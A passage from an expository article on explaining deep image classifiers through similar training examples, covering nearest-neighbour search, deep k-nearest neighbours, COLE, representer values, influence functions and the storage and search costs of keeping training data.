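# Explaining a deep network's predictions by similar training examples

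## What is an explanation by example?

An explanation by example accounts for a program's prediction by showing other examples, usually ones the program learned from. For an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, these examples are pictures. In *Improving Trust in Deep Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, Lee, Clarke and colleagues built a classifier for a drone that has to follow a forest trail. It takes a photo from the drone's front camera and outputs "left", "centre" or "right", depending on where the drone is heading relative to the trail. It also returns three older photos with their labels. Usually all three have the label that the classifier has just output, and in the typical cases that Lee and colleagues print, they show much the same foliage, rocks and light as the new photo. The three photos serve as the explanation, which is that the new photo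 gets the label "left", for example, because it resembles older photos with that label.

A person can use this answer without knowing any mathematics. If the older photos look like the new one, they give the label some support, and Lee and colleagues suggest treating a lack of resemblance as a reason to distrust it. However, the photos were chosen by a calculation on the network's internal numbers rather than by a person.

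### From a photo to a representation

The three photos come from the training set, the labelled examples the network learned from. For the trail classifier, a hiker collected these examples by walking forest paths with three cameras on his head, one facing forward and the others angled to the left and right. Each photo's label came from the camera that took it. Lee and colleagues trained on 15,488 of these photos and kept 5,184 for testing.

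A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The weights start random. During training, a program runs labelled photos through the layers, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors are small. After that, the network ordinarily predicts labels using its weights, without using the training photos again.

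A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer outputs for that input. In the trail network, a photo enters as 101 by 101 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 30,603 numbers. The penultimate (second-to-last) layer outputs 200 numbers. The final layer turns those 200 into three scores, one for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Since the final layer has no other input, two photos with the same penultimate representation get the same scores, however different their pixels.

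Representations from different layers group pictures differently. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 20 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for small patterns) on 50,000 small photos of animals and vehicles. At various layers, they looked up the training photos most similar to one test photo, a blue car on a white background. At the earliest layers, the matches had the same blue and white colours and smooth surfaces, whatever the object. Around the middle, they had a similar bonnet, with headlights and tyres in similar places. At the last layers, some matches hardly looked like the test photo, though they still showed a land vehicle with wheels. These descriptions are the researchers' own reading of the matches for one photo, so they are more an illustration than a measurement.

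### Searching for nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour search finds the k stored examples whose representations lie closest to that of a new input, the query. A program first runs each training photo through the network once and stores its representation at one layer, along with the photo and its label. For each query, the program computes the representation at the same layer, measures its distance to every stored representation and returns the k closest examples. The user chooses k. Lee and colleagues set it to three, while Dong and colleagues showed ten neighbours for each photo.

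"Closest" depends on a definition of distance. Write u and v for two representations of m numbers each. Euclidean distance is the familiar straight-line distance, extended from two dimensions to m:

E(u, v) = √[(u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (uₘ − vₘ)²]

Cosine distance compares directions instead:

C(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, its Euclidean distance from the origin. Cosine distance depends on the directions of the two lists but not on their lengths. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

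A small case shows the whole procedure. Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers, the query's representation is q = (3, 4), and the store holds four training photos:

| Stored photo | Representation | Label | Euclidean distance to q | Cosine distance to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | left | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (4, 3) | centre | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| C | (0, 5) | left | 3.16 | 0.20 |
| D | (5, 0) | centre | 4.47 | 0.40 |

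For photo B, the Euclidean distance is √[(3 − 4)² + (4 − 3)²] = √2, or about 1.41. Both q and B have length 5, so the cosine distance is 1 − (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The same formulas give the distances in the other rows.

With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of q are B, C and D by Euclidean distance and A, B and C by cosine distance. Photo A lies in the same direction as q but twice as far out, so its cosine distance from q is zero even though it is the farthest of the four by Euclidean distance. If the neighbours vote on the label, the result is "centre" with Euclidean distance and "left" with cosine distance, each by two to one. A photo's nearest neighbours therefore depend on the choice of layer, distance and k. Dong and colleagues chose cosine distance partly because operations inside a network can rescale a representation, and they did not want this rescaling to affect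 the ranking.

An explanation by example doesn't require the neighbours to vote on the label. In the trail classifier, the three neighbours vote and the winning label replaces the output of the network's final layer, so the photos shown are the ones that produced the label. Another option is to keep the network's own prediction and show the neighbours beside it, in which case their labels may differ from the prediction.

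Finding similar training examples by comparing raw pixels cannot explain what a particular network did, because the distances between pixels are the same whichever network made the prediction. *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), cites earlier work by Hanawa and colleagues to argue that distances between raw inputs reveal something about the data but little about the model.

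### From Caruana to Lipton

The idea goes back to the 1990s. In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed using a trained model to measure the distance between cases. They intended the method for medicine, and their neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia. As Keane and Kenny (2019) describe it in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, the method took the outputs of the network's hidden units (those between input and output) for a new patient and computed their Euclidean distance from the hidden-unit outputs for every patient in the training set. The closest patients served as the explanation. This is the same search as in the example above, with patients instead of photos. Keane and Kenny add that the 1999 paper contains no detailed results and no user trials.

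Around the same time, Shin and Park published a related method. They also retrieved past cases to explain a network's output, but they compared the inputs, weighting each variable by its importance to the network. One of their schemes sets a variable to zero, records how much the prediction changes, and averages that change over the training set. Weighting individual variables makes sense when each is a measurement on a semiconductor production line, one of their applications. In a photo, each variable is one colour value of one pixel, which means little by itself. For photos, Lee and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both followed Caruana in using the hidden layers.

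In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) reported that simply supplying the nearest neighbour had shortcomings. They argued for choosing cases by how useful they are in an explanation. They also pointed out that the person who receives a case may not see why it is relevant, a complaint that has persisted.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) classifies explanation by example as a form of post-hoc explanation. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information after the fact, often without showing how the model works. He credits Caruana and colleagues with suggesting explanation by example. In his illustration, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because, to the model, it looks a lot like certain other tumours. He compares this to doctors citing case studies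 to support a treatment. He also warns that post-hoc explanations can mislead, because people who tune an explanation method to satisfy its audience may end up with explanations that are plausible but wrong.

Later researchers varied the search. In 2018, for example, Papernot and McDaniel ran it at every layer instead of one in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. Researchers were slower to test whether the search helped people. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results in 2019 and identified 34 papers in which retrieved cases explained a separate neural network. Across all the papers they examined, fewer than five had adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier to interpret. By 2023 there was more evidence. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, but this does not establish that the users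 understood the network correctly.

### Similarity, influence and prototypes

One way to choose the examples is by similarity, which means picking the training examples whose representations are nearest to the query's, as in the trail classifier. This method doesn't change the trained network.

Influence concerns how the network came to have its weights. The influence of a training example on a prediction is the change in that prediction, or in its error, that would follow from removing the example and training again. In symbols, let L(w) be the error on the query when the network has weights w. If w comes from training on the full set and w₋ᵢ from training on everything except example i, then

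influence of example i = L(w₋ᵢ) − L(w)

A large positive value means the network would have done worse on this query without example i. Computing this exactly for the trail photos would take 15,488 more rounds of training, so researchers estimate it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, describes one such estimate, the influence function, which uses derivatives of the error instead of retraining. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* reports that Koh and Liang used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected a particular decision, and notes that the method needs access to the training set.

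The training photos most similar to a query can be different from those that most influence the network's prediction. The hiker's cameras recorded ten frames a second, so they took dozens of nearly identical photos when he stood still for a few seconds. Any of these might be a close neighbour of a query from the same spot, but removing one would barely change the network's weights because the rest would remain. A single mislabelled photo of an unusual stretch of trail could influence predictions for such stretches much more, whether or not it was among the nearest neighbours.

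A prototype is an example, or part of one, that stands for many. Someone can select prototypes from a data set, or a network can learn them during training. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) presents a network that learns them. An encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and a layer stores a set of learned lists, each resembling the encoding of a training input. The network classifies a new picture by comparing its encoding with these few prototypes, whereas a nearest-neighbour search would compare it with thousands of photos. Later networks learn prototypes for parts of a picture and match patches of a new image to patches from training images. Papernot and McDaniel use the word more loosely, for ordinary nearest neighbours, which are not chosen to represent other examples.

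From here on, the main subject is explanation by similarity. It works on an already trained network whose layers can be inspected, without retraining or a special design. Classifying a photo requires only the network's weights, but showing its neighbours also requires some or all of the training photos, so the network's owner must store them for as long as anyone may want an explanation.

Similar examples do not show which of their shared features the label depended on. For example, a new trail photo and its three neighbours may share a rock face, a patch of bright sky and a path that runs off to one side, and a person looking at them may well guess wrong about which of these mattered.

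The nearest training examples can give a developer a handful of doubtful labels to check. Keane and Kenny reproduce a case in which a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images look like sixes but are labelled 0. These images do not show which pen stroke led to the prediction.

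## Do the neighbours reflect what the network computed?

Neighbours are part of the decision only if they vote on it, as in the trail classifier, where swapping them could change the label. Neighbours shown beside a network's own prediction could be replaced with random photos without changing that prediction.

Keane and Kenny sorted the literature by this difference. They read 34 papers on twin systems, their name for a network paired with retrieved cases that explain it, and 56 on other hybrids. Most of the 56 described pipelines, in which the network supplies features or weights and a nearest-neighbour search makes the prediction. The neighbours in a pipeline accurately explain its output, but they explain the original network's output only if the pipeline and the network behave alike, which someone has to check.

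### A vote in place of the final layer

Lee and colleagues' trail classifier is a pipeline in which a vote of three neighbours replaces the trained network's final layer. If the neighbours have three different labels, the classifier uses the label of the closest one. This replacement leaves most of the network unchanged, since the final layer holds only 603 of its 131,843 weights.

On the 5,184 test photos, the hybrid was right 89.8% of the time and the original network 89.1%. This suggests that voting reduces accuracy little, if at all, on this task. The 0.7-point gap doesn't show that voting is better, because Lee and colleagues saw minor variations between training runs.

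However, two networks with similar accuracy can make different predictions. The original network was wrong on 10.9% of the photos and the hybrid on 10.2%. They can disagree about a photo only if at least one of them is wrong, so these error rates are compatible with disagreement on anywhere from 0.7% to 21.1% of the photos. This matters to anyone who wants to use the hybrid's neighbours to explain the original network, but not for a drone that flies with the hybrid, because the hybrid is then making the decisions.

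Lee and colleagues also counted how the neighbours voted. Their counts give the following accuracies:

| Vote | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three neighbours agree | 4,287 | 261 | 94% |
| Any other vote | 366 | 270 | 58% |
| All test photos | 4,653 | 531 | 90% |

They conclude from these counts that the vote does not reliably indicate whether a prediction is correct, partly because, they say, the majority of the errors also came from unanimous votes. In fact, 261 of the 531 errors did, which is 49%.

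The conclusion holds if "reliable" means that a unanimous vote guarantees a correct label. About one unanimous vote in 17 was wrong, which is a high error rate for an aircraft flying among trees. But the vote is still informative, since split votes were wrong about seven times as often as unanimous ones. The 636 photos with split votes made up 12% of the test set and included 270 of the 531 errors. Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting these cases, which seems inconsistent with their conclusion about the vote.

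Some of the voting neighbours looked wrong to the researchers. For one test photo, the second neighbour seemed out of place and looked less like the photo than the third did. It still counted in the vote, so an accurate explanation of the hybrid's decision should include it, even if it puzzles the viewer.

### Counting labels at every layer

A vote at the penultimate layer ignores the neighbours at all the earlier layers. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel used the neighbours at every layer to judge how well the training set supports a prediction. Their method, deep k-nearest neighbours, also needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled images kept out of training. It works as follows:

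1. The program runs every training image through the network and stores its representation at each layer.
2. For a new image x, it finds the k nearest training images at each layer by cosine similarity and collects their labels. Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75.
3. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity N(x, j). A low count means that most neighbours support j.
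4. It computes the same count for every calibration image, using that image's correct label.
5. It turns each N(x, j) into an empirical p-value, the fraction of calibration images whose count is at least as high:

pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration images with nonconformity ≥ N(x, j)) / (number of calibration images)

The program predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. The method also reports a "confidence", which is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

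Suppose a network has two layers and k is 5, so a new trail photo has ten neighbours. Eight are labelled "left", two "centre" and none "right". The nonconformity is 2 for "left", 8 for "centre" and 10 for "right". Suppose ten calibration photos have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Five of these are 2 or more, so the p-value for "left" is 5/10 = 0.5. One is 8 or more, so the p-value for "centre" is 0.1. None reaches 10, so the p-value for "right" is 0. The program predicts "left" with credibility 0.5 and confidence 0.9.

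A credibility of 0.5 means that half of the calibration photos had at least as many neighbours with the wrong label, so the new photo is quite ordinary. It does not mean that the label has an even chance of being right. If even the best label had differed from the labels of six of the new photo's ten neighbours, the credibility would have been 0.2, because only two of the calibration photos have counts of 6 or more.

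Papernot and McDaniel compared the neighbour method with the unmodified network on three tasks. The network's accuracy was 99.2% on handwritten digits, 90.6% on photographed house numbers and 93.4% on traffic signs. The neighbour method's was 99.1%, 90.9% and 93.6%, respectively. The calibration sets held 750 images for each digit task and 850 for the traffic signs.

Credibility was more useful on images that belonged to none of the network's classes. When the researchers gave the handwriting network pictures of letters, its average score for the top label was 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. When they gave the house-number network pictures of animals and vehicles, the averages were 52% and 15%.

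They also tried adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. One attack cut the handwriting network's accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbour method still labelled 94.4% of the altered digits correctly. At the early layers, the neighbours of such images still came from the original class, and the wrong class took over later, so the neighbours showed roughly where the calculation went wrong. But the two accuracy figures also imply that, for at least 93.7% of the altered digits, the neighbours supported the correct label while the network gave a wrong one. Those neighbours cannot be the reason for the network's label. When the researchers designed an attack against the neighbour method itself, it succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers, though it often changed the pictures enough to confuse a person as well.

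After the search, the credibility calculation uses only the neighbours' labels, so two photos whose neighbours have the same labels at every layer get the same credibility, whatever the photos show. High credibility for "left" means that the training set supports "left" for photos the network represents this way, but that support could come from the path, the trees or the angle of the light.

### The choice of layer

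In 2025, Dong and colleagues went back to using one layer at a time and asked which layer to use. In their method, the k nearest training images vote, each with a weight of 1/k, so each image in a ten-image explanation gets a tenth of the vote. They call these weights an example attribution. The weights describe the neighbour vote exactly, but they do not measure how much each image affected the network during training, and the network's final layer plays no part in them.

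The tests used a trained network of 20 convolutional layers and three sets of images. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours, k. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the neighbours' vote was most accurate at the middle layers, where it was more accurate than the network itself. For small photos of animals and vehicles, the vote roughly matched the network at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15, where the neighbours of one car photo included images from several other classes.

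Dong and colleagues judge a layer by its accuracy, which is reasonable for a classifier but can mislead when the goal is to explain the original network. If the vote at a middle layer is more accurate than the network, it must give a different label for some images, and for those images the neighbours support a label that the network did not output. The sharp drop at layer 15, right beside a layer that worked well, is also a reason not to choose a layer by rule of thumb.

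### Weighting by contribution

Later layers may rely heavily on some of the numbers in a layer's representation and barely use others. Euclidean and cosine distance don't account for this. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) proposed comparing each number's contribution to the score instead. If a score is a weighted sum, each number's contribution is the number times its weight, and the contributions add up to the score (apart from a constant). Their method, COLE (Contributions Oriented Local Explanations), replaces each representation with its list of contributions to the predicted class and then searches for neighbours among those lists.

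The earlier example with four stored photos shows the difference. The query was q = (3, 4), and its nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance was photo B at (4, 3), labelled "centre". Suppose the final layer uses the weights (0.1, 1) for "left" and (1, 0.1) for "centre". The query's score for "left" is 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4.3, and its score for "centre" is 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4, so the network predicts "left" even though the nearest neighbour is labelled "centre".

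The query's contributions to "left" are (0.3, 4). The network predicts "centre" for photo B, with contributions (4, 0.3), so the distance between the two lists is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5.23. Photo C, at (0, 5), has contributions (0, 5) to "left" and is 1.04 from the query. Photo A is 4.01 away and photo D is 6.17 away. The order is now C, A, B, D, and the two closest photos both have the label "left", which the network also predicts for the query.

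When several layers separate the representation from the scores, no single weight connects a number in the representation to a class. Kenny and Keane then estimate each number's contribution with existing techniques for making saliency maps, which mark the regions of an image that most affected a network's output. These techniques start from the predicted class's score and work back through the layers, dividing the score among the numbers at an earlier layer.

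To test the weighting, Kenny and Keane measured agreement, the share of test images for which the neighbour search and the network predict the same label. This is the quantity missing from a comparison of accuracies. They first removed the training images that the network misclassified, so that a wrong match would count against the weighting rather than against the network's own mistakes. With one neighbour per image and the DeepLIFT saliency technique, the results on images were:

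| Images and network | Agreement without weighting | Agreement with COLE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.62% | 99.99% |
| Clothing | 95.17% | 99.92% |
| Animals and vehicles, 128 numbers per image | 81.07% | 99.72% |
| Animals and vehicles, 1,000 numbers per image | 78.32% | 99.99% |
| Animals and vehicles, 572-layer pre-trained network | 70.48% | 98.38% |

Leaving the misclassified training images in lowered agreement but barely changed the ranking of the methods. On seven tabular datasets, COLE with DeepLIFT averaged 0.990, compared with 0.911 for an unweighted search. Shin and Park's older scheme, which sets each variable to zero to see how much it matters, averaged 0.944.

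Unweighted neighbours are a serious problem for anyone who shows them beside a prediction. In the harder tasks, the nearest neighbour pointed to a different label for about a fifth to nearly a third of the test images. Poché and colleagues note that such neighbours confuse people, because a similar example ought to have the same prediction as the new image.

COLE's near-perfect figures are less impressive than they look. COLE computes an image's contributions only after the network has predicted a class, and it uses that class's score in the calculation. In the small example, photo B moved away from the query mostly because the program used the "centre" weights for B and the "left" weights for the query. Images with the same predicted class tend to end up together for this reason alone. An explanation of the network should therefore reach high agreement at a minimum, but high agreement doesn't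 establish that these are the right images within the class. Kenny and Keane say that agreement doesn't test whether the cases explain well, and they left user studies for later. Their method also depends on saliency techniques, and Poché and colleagues cite work from after 2019 that questions whether those techniques capture a network's internal process.

### Splitting the score among training images

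One can ask how much each training image adds to the score instead of which images are near. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under certain conditions, the score is exactly a sum with one term for each training image.

Write fᵢ for the penultimate representation of training image i and w for the final layer's weights for one class, so that the class score of a query with representation q is w · q. Suppose training minimises the average error over n images plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which discourages large weights. Once training has settled at a point where small changes to w no longer help, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

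(1/n) (g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + gₙfₙ) + 2λw = 0

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the error on image i changes as its score for this class rises. Solving for w gives

w = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ, where aᵢ = −gᵢ / (2λn)

The final layer's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training representations. Taking the product with q gives the score:

w · q = a₁(f₁ · q) + a₂(f₂ · q) + … + aₙ(fₙ · q)

Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. It is large when the training image resembles the query (a large fᵢ · q) and strongly affects the final layer (a large aᵢ). A positive representer value raises the class score, and a negative one lowers it. With the usual error measure for classifiers, aᵢ is positive for images with the class's label and negative for images with other labels, and its magnitude is largest for images that the network still classifies poorly.

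In the small example, the weights for "left" were (0.1, 1). The following invented values of aᵢ produce them:

| Photo | Label | aᵢ | fᵢ · q | Term in the "left" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| B | centre | −0.10 | 24 | −2.4 |
| C | left | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| D | centre | −0.02 | 15 | −0.3 |

The terms add up to the earlier score of 4.3. Photo A contributes most, although it was the farthest of the four by Euclidean distance. Photo B was the closest, and it counts against the prediction.

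Different sets of values can give the same exact sum but rank the photos differently. The values 0.05, −0.025, 0.135 and −0.02 also produce the weights (0.1, 1) and the score 4.3, but with them photo C contributes more than photo A. The formula for aᵢ picks one set of values, but it applies only if the final layer was trained with the penalty and training had settled. For the many networks that don't meet these conditions, Yeh and colleagues refit the final layer with the penalty so that its outputs stay close to the original ones. In a check on small photos of animals and vehicles, refitting took less than a minute, and the correlation between the actual outputs and the sums was almost 1. The sum runs over the whole training set, however, so the three or four images that a person sees may account for only a small part of the score.

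The negative terms can still be informative. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that recognised animals with over 90% accuracy. It misclassified 15 of 181 test photos of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photos were among the strongest negative terms for "antelope". Each showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and was labelled as that other animal. The researchers infer that training on these labels made the network suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside something large. They suggest cleaning such photos from the training set or allowing several labels per photo. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the network without the four photos or with better labels.

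They also compared representer values with influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change without a given training example. For one test image and all the training images in the animals-and-vehicles set, influence functions took 267 seconds on average. Representer values took 0.1 seconds, after a single refit of 7 seconds. In a sample of 1,000 test images, the influence function was exactly zero for every training image in over 30% of cases, so it gave no examples to show. In another experiment, they flipped 40% of the labels in a set of cars and horses. Checking images in order of either measure uncovered about the same number of flipped labels, but accuracy after retraining was higher with representer values.

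The speed comes partly from leaving out most of the network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a later survey, points out that representer values depend only on the representation that enters the final layer, while influence functions use the entire model. A representer value therefore gives a training image's share in the final layer's calculation, but not its effect on the earlier layers that produced the representation.

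### Testing the measure of similarity

With so many rankings available, researchers need a way to reject bad ones. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), Hanawa and colleagues set minimal requirements for similarity measures. One test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. If a measure still retrieves much the same examples, it depends on the data rather than on what the network learned. Two further tests assess plausibility by checking whether the retrieved examples belong to the same class and subclass as the input. Some measures failed, and the cosine similarity of gradients performed best. It compares two examples by how each would change the network's weights during training, rather than by their representations.

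Passing such tests qualifies a measure for consideration but does not show that it is correct. In 2023, Poché and colleagues still found it unclear whether any one approach was better than the rest.

More recently, *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana, 2025) proposed a way to rank training images without choosing a layer or a distance. For a given query, a program first computes a faint pattern that hardly alters the network's output when added to the query. It then briefly trains the final layer to put the query with the pattern into an extra dummy class, while the query without the pattern keeps its label. Training images are meant to keep their labels with or without the pattern. Finally, the program adds the pattern to every training image and ranks the images by their probability of being in the dummy class. Images that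 the network treats much like the query should get the highest probabilities.

To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 200 queries from the training set, so that the correct nearest neighbour of each query was the same image. With unaltered queries, their method did about as well as Euclidean and cosine distance at the penultimate layer. When they darkened the queries or added random noise, their method found the original image more consistently than those distances did on all four sets of images. This is a weakness in the ordinary search, because a modest change in lighting can give a user a different set of photos. But it isn't clear that stability is always desirable. If darkening a photo changes what the network computes, a faithful list of neighbours should change as well.

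Ghosh and colleagues also asked two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, to choose the best-looking set of neighbours for each of 200 test images. The models chose the new method's set in 76.5% to 97% of cases, depending on the images, the network and which model was judging. The prompt printed in the paper labelled one set as coming from the "proposed method", which could have biased the choice. Because the models saw only the pictures, they could assess how much the pictures looked alike, but not whether the network treated them alike.

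The method also retrains the final layer for every query, so the network that ranks the neighbours is not quite the one that made the prediction. Ghosh and colleagues limited this training to one pass through the data because further passes led to less relevant neighbours. Their method failed to retrieve the right neighbours for adversarially altered queries, as did Euclidean and cosine distance.

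## What does keeping the whole training set cost, and can it be avoided?

Explanation by example requires more storage than ordinary prediction because the training photos must be kept to show people. With a small network, the photos take up far more space than the network does.

The trail network's 131,843 weights take 0.53 MB at four bytes each. Each training photo has 30,603 colour values, stored at one byte each. The 15,488 photos that Lee and colleagues trained on therefore take 474 MB uncompressed, about 900 times the size of the network. Even if compression shrank every photo to a tenth of its size, the set would take about 90 times as much space as the network.

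Most of the storage is for the photos, which are kept for people to look at. The search uses only their penultimate representations. Each representation has 200 numbers and takes 800 bytes, so the whole set takes 12.4 MB.

A larger example is ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with about 25.6 million weights, trained on ImageNet, a public collection with about 1.28 million labelled training photos. ResNet-50 takes photos of 224 by 224 pixels, and its penultimate layer outputs 2,048 numbers for each one.

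| What the owner stores | Trail network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.53 MB | 102 MB |
| Penultimate representations | 12.4 MB | 10.5 GB |
| Photos, uncompressed | 474 MB | 193 GB |
| Outputs of all layers | 30.9 GB | about 57 TB |

Deep k-nearest neighbours (2018) counts neighbours' labels at every layer, so it needs the storage listed in the last row. In the trail network, the first layer outputs 99 × 99 × 32 = 313,632 numbers for each photo, and all the layers together output 498,155. At four bytes each, all 498,155 take up nearly 2 MB per photo, or 65 times the size of the photo itself. The ResNet-50 figure counts only the outputs of its convolutional layers, roughly 11 million numbers per photo.

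Apart from the last row, these amounts are not large by modern standards. A phone can hold 474 MB and a laptop can hold 193 GB. Storage is harder for a drone, which has to carry its own, but it doesn't need to carry the photos. The hybrid classifier votes using only representations and labels, so the drone could store those and send the index numbers of the three neighbours to a ground station that holds the photos.

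Even the full set of original photos differs from what the network learned from. During training, Lee and colleagues randomly rotated the photos by up to 18 degrees and sheared and zoomed them by up to 20%. Keeping every altered copy would multiply the storage needed by the number of passes through the data. Showing the original photo is a sensible way to save space, but it leaves out the variation the network trained on.

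### Search time and hashing

The store takes up space and also takes time to search, and a method can reduce one without reducing the other. Comparing a new photo with all 15,488 penultimate representations takes about 3.1 million multiplications, less than a tenth of the roughly 33.6 million needed to run the photo through the trail network. For ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the search takes 2.6 billion multiplications and the network roughly 4 billion. But searching every layer of the trail network would take about 7.7 billion multiplications per photo, some 230 times as many as the prediction.

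Lee and colleagues searched with a ball tree, which avoids some of the comparisons. A ball tree groups the stored representations into nested balls, each with a centre c and a radius r. No representation inside a ball can be closer to the query q than E(q, c) − r. If the centre is 10 from the query and the radius is 3, nothing in the ball is closer than 7, so a program that has already found k neighbours closer than 7 can skip the ball without missing any of the k nearest.

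This reasoning holds for Euclidean distance, and also for cosine distance if the program first scales every representation to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two scaled representations is twice their cosine distance, so both distances give the same ranking. The method tends to save less work when representations have more dimensions, because the balls overlap more and the program can skip fewer of them.

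For long representations, Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which turns each representation into a short code in such a way that similar representations are likely to get the same code. The program computes the codes of all the stored images in advance and files each image under its code. For a new query, it measures distances only to the images with the same code.

A simple version for cosine distance works as follows:

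1. The program picks a random direction r and gives each representation u the bit 1 if r · u is positive and 0 otherwise. Two representations at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180.
2. It repeats this for b random directions to make a code of b bits. The chance that two representations have the same code is (1 − θ/180)ᵇ.
3. It builds T tables, each with its own random directions. A stored image becomes a candidate if its code matches the query's in at least one table, which happens with probability 1 − [1 − (1 − θ/180)ᵇ]ᵀ.

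In the earlier example with four stored photos, the query was q = (3, 4). With ten bits and ten tables, the chances are:

| Stored photo | Angle to q | Same code in one table | Becomes a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| B | 16° | 39% | 99% |
| C | 37° | 10% | 66% |
| D | 53° | 3% | 26% |
| A photo at right angles to q | 90° | 0.1% | 1% |

The program almost always finds the close photos and rarely checks distant ones. More bits make the codes more selective, and more tables make the program less likely to miss a close neighbour. Papernot and McDaniel used a version that adapts the hash functions to the data.

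Hashing speeds up the search but doesn't reduce storage. The program still needs the representations to measure distances to the candidates, the viewer still needs the images, and the hash tables take some extra space. Hashing can also miss a true neighbour. This matters little when a method counts the labels of 75 neighbours at every layer, but it matters more when a person sees only three photos, since one of the closest might be missing without any sign of it.

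### Retraining

The stored representations depend on the network's weights, so retraining the network makes all of them out of date. If the owner doesn't recompute them, the program will compare new queries with representations that the network no longer produces for the stored images.

Updating the store means running every training image through the new network, which takes about 520 billion multiplications for the trail photos. Training takes roughly three times as much work per image because it also involves calculating how to adjust the weights, so an update takes about a third as much work as one pass of training. Training usually takes many passes, so the extra time is modest.

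However, the update requires the original images. An owner who had kept only the representations could still run a vote with the old network, but could not compute new representations after retraining. Explaining a decision made before the retraining also requires the old weights or the old representations. A company that updates its classifier every month and has to answer questions about the past year would need twelve sets of representations, which for ImageNet and ResNet-50 would take up 126 GB in addition to the photos.

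### Why influence costs more

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had been absent, and they need a gradient for each example. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the network. Each number is the rate at which the error on the example changes as that weight changes. Write tᵢ for the gradient of training example i, s for the gradient of the query, and H for a matrix that describes how the average training error curves as the weights change. Apart from a constant factor,

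estimated influence of example i = s · (H⁻¹tᵢ)

One gradient takes as much space as the network, since it has one number per weight. Storing a gradient for each trail photo would take 8.2 GB, about 17 times as much as the photos. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the gradients would take 131 TB. The matrix H has a row and a column for every weight, so it would take about 70 GB even for the trail network. In practice, researchers approximate it. Representer values avoid most of this storage because they use only the final layer.

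The problem is much bigger for language models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives the size of a single gradient as 62.4 GB for a model with 32 billion weights, even at two bytes per number. Storing one gradient for each of a million training examples would take 62.4 petabytes.

Recomputing the gradients for each batch of queries avoids storing them, but it takes a long time. The alternative is to store them in compressed form. A layer's gradient is a table with one row per output and one column per input. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) first shrinks this table with random projections, then approximates it by the product of one column and one row, or of a few of each. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, shrinking both sides by a factor of eight leaves 96 × 96 = 9,216 numbers. One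 column and one row together have 192, which is 48 times fewer.

To measure what this loses, Li and colleagues retrained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on random subsets of its roughly 233,000 training texts. For each subset, they added up the estimated influences of its texts and compared the sums with how the retrained models behaved. The quality score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect method and about 0 for a useless one. LoGRA is an earlier method that stores the projected tables in full. A GiB is about 1.07 GB.

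| Method | Quality | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.010 | 0.33 GiB | 0.15 seconds |
| LoGRA, medium store | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB | 56 seconds |
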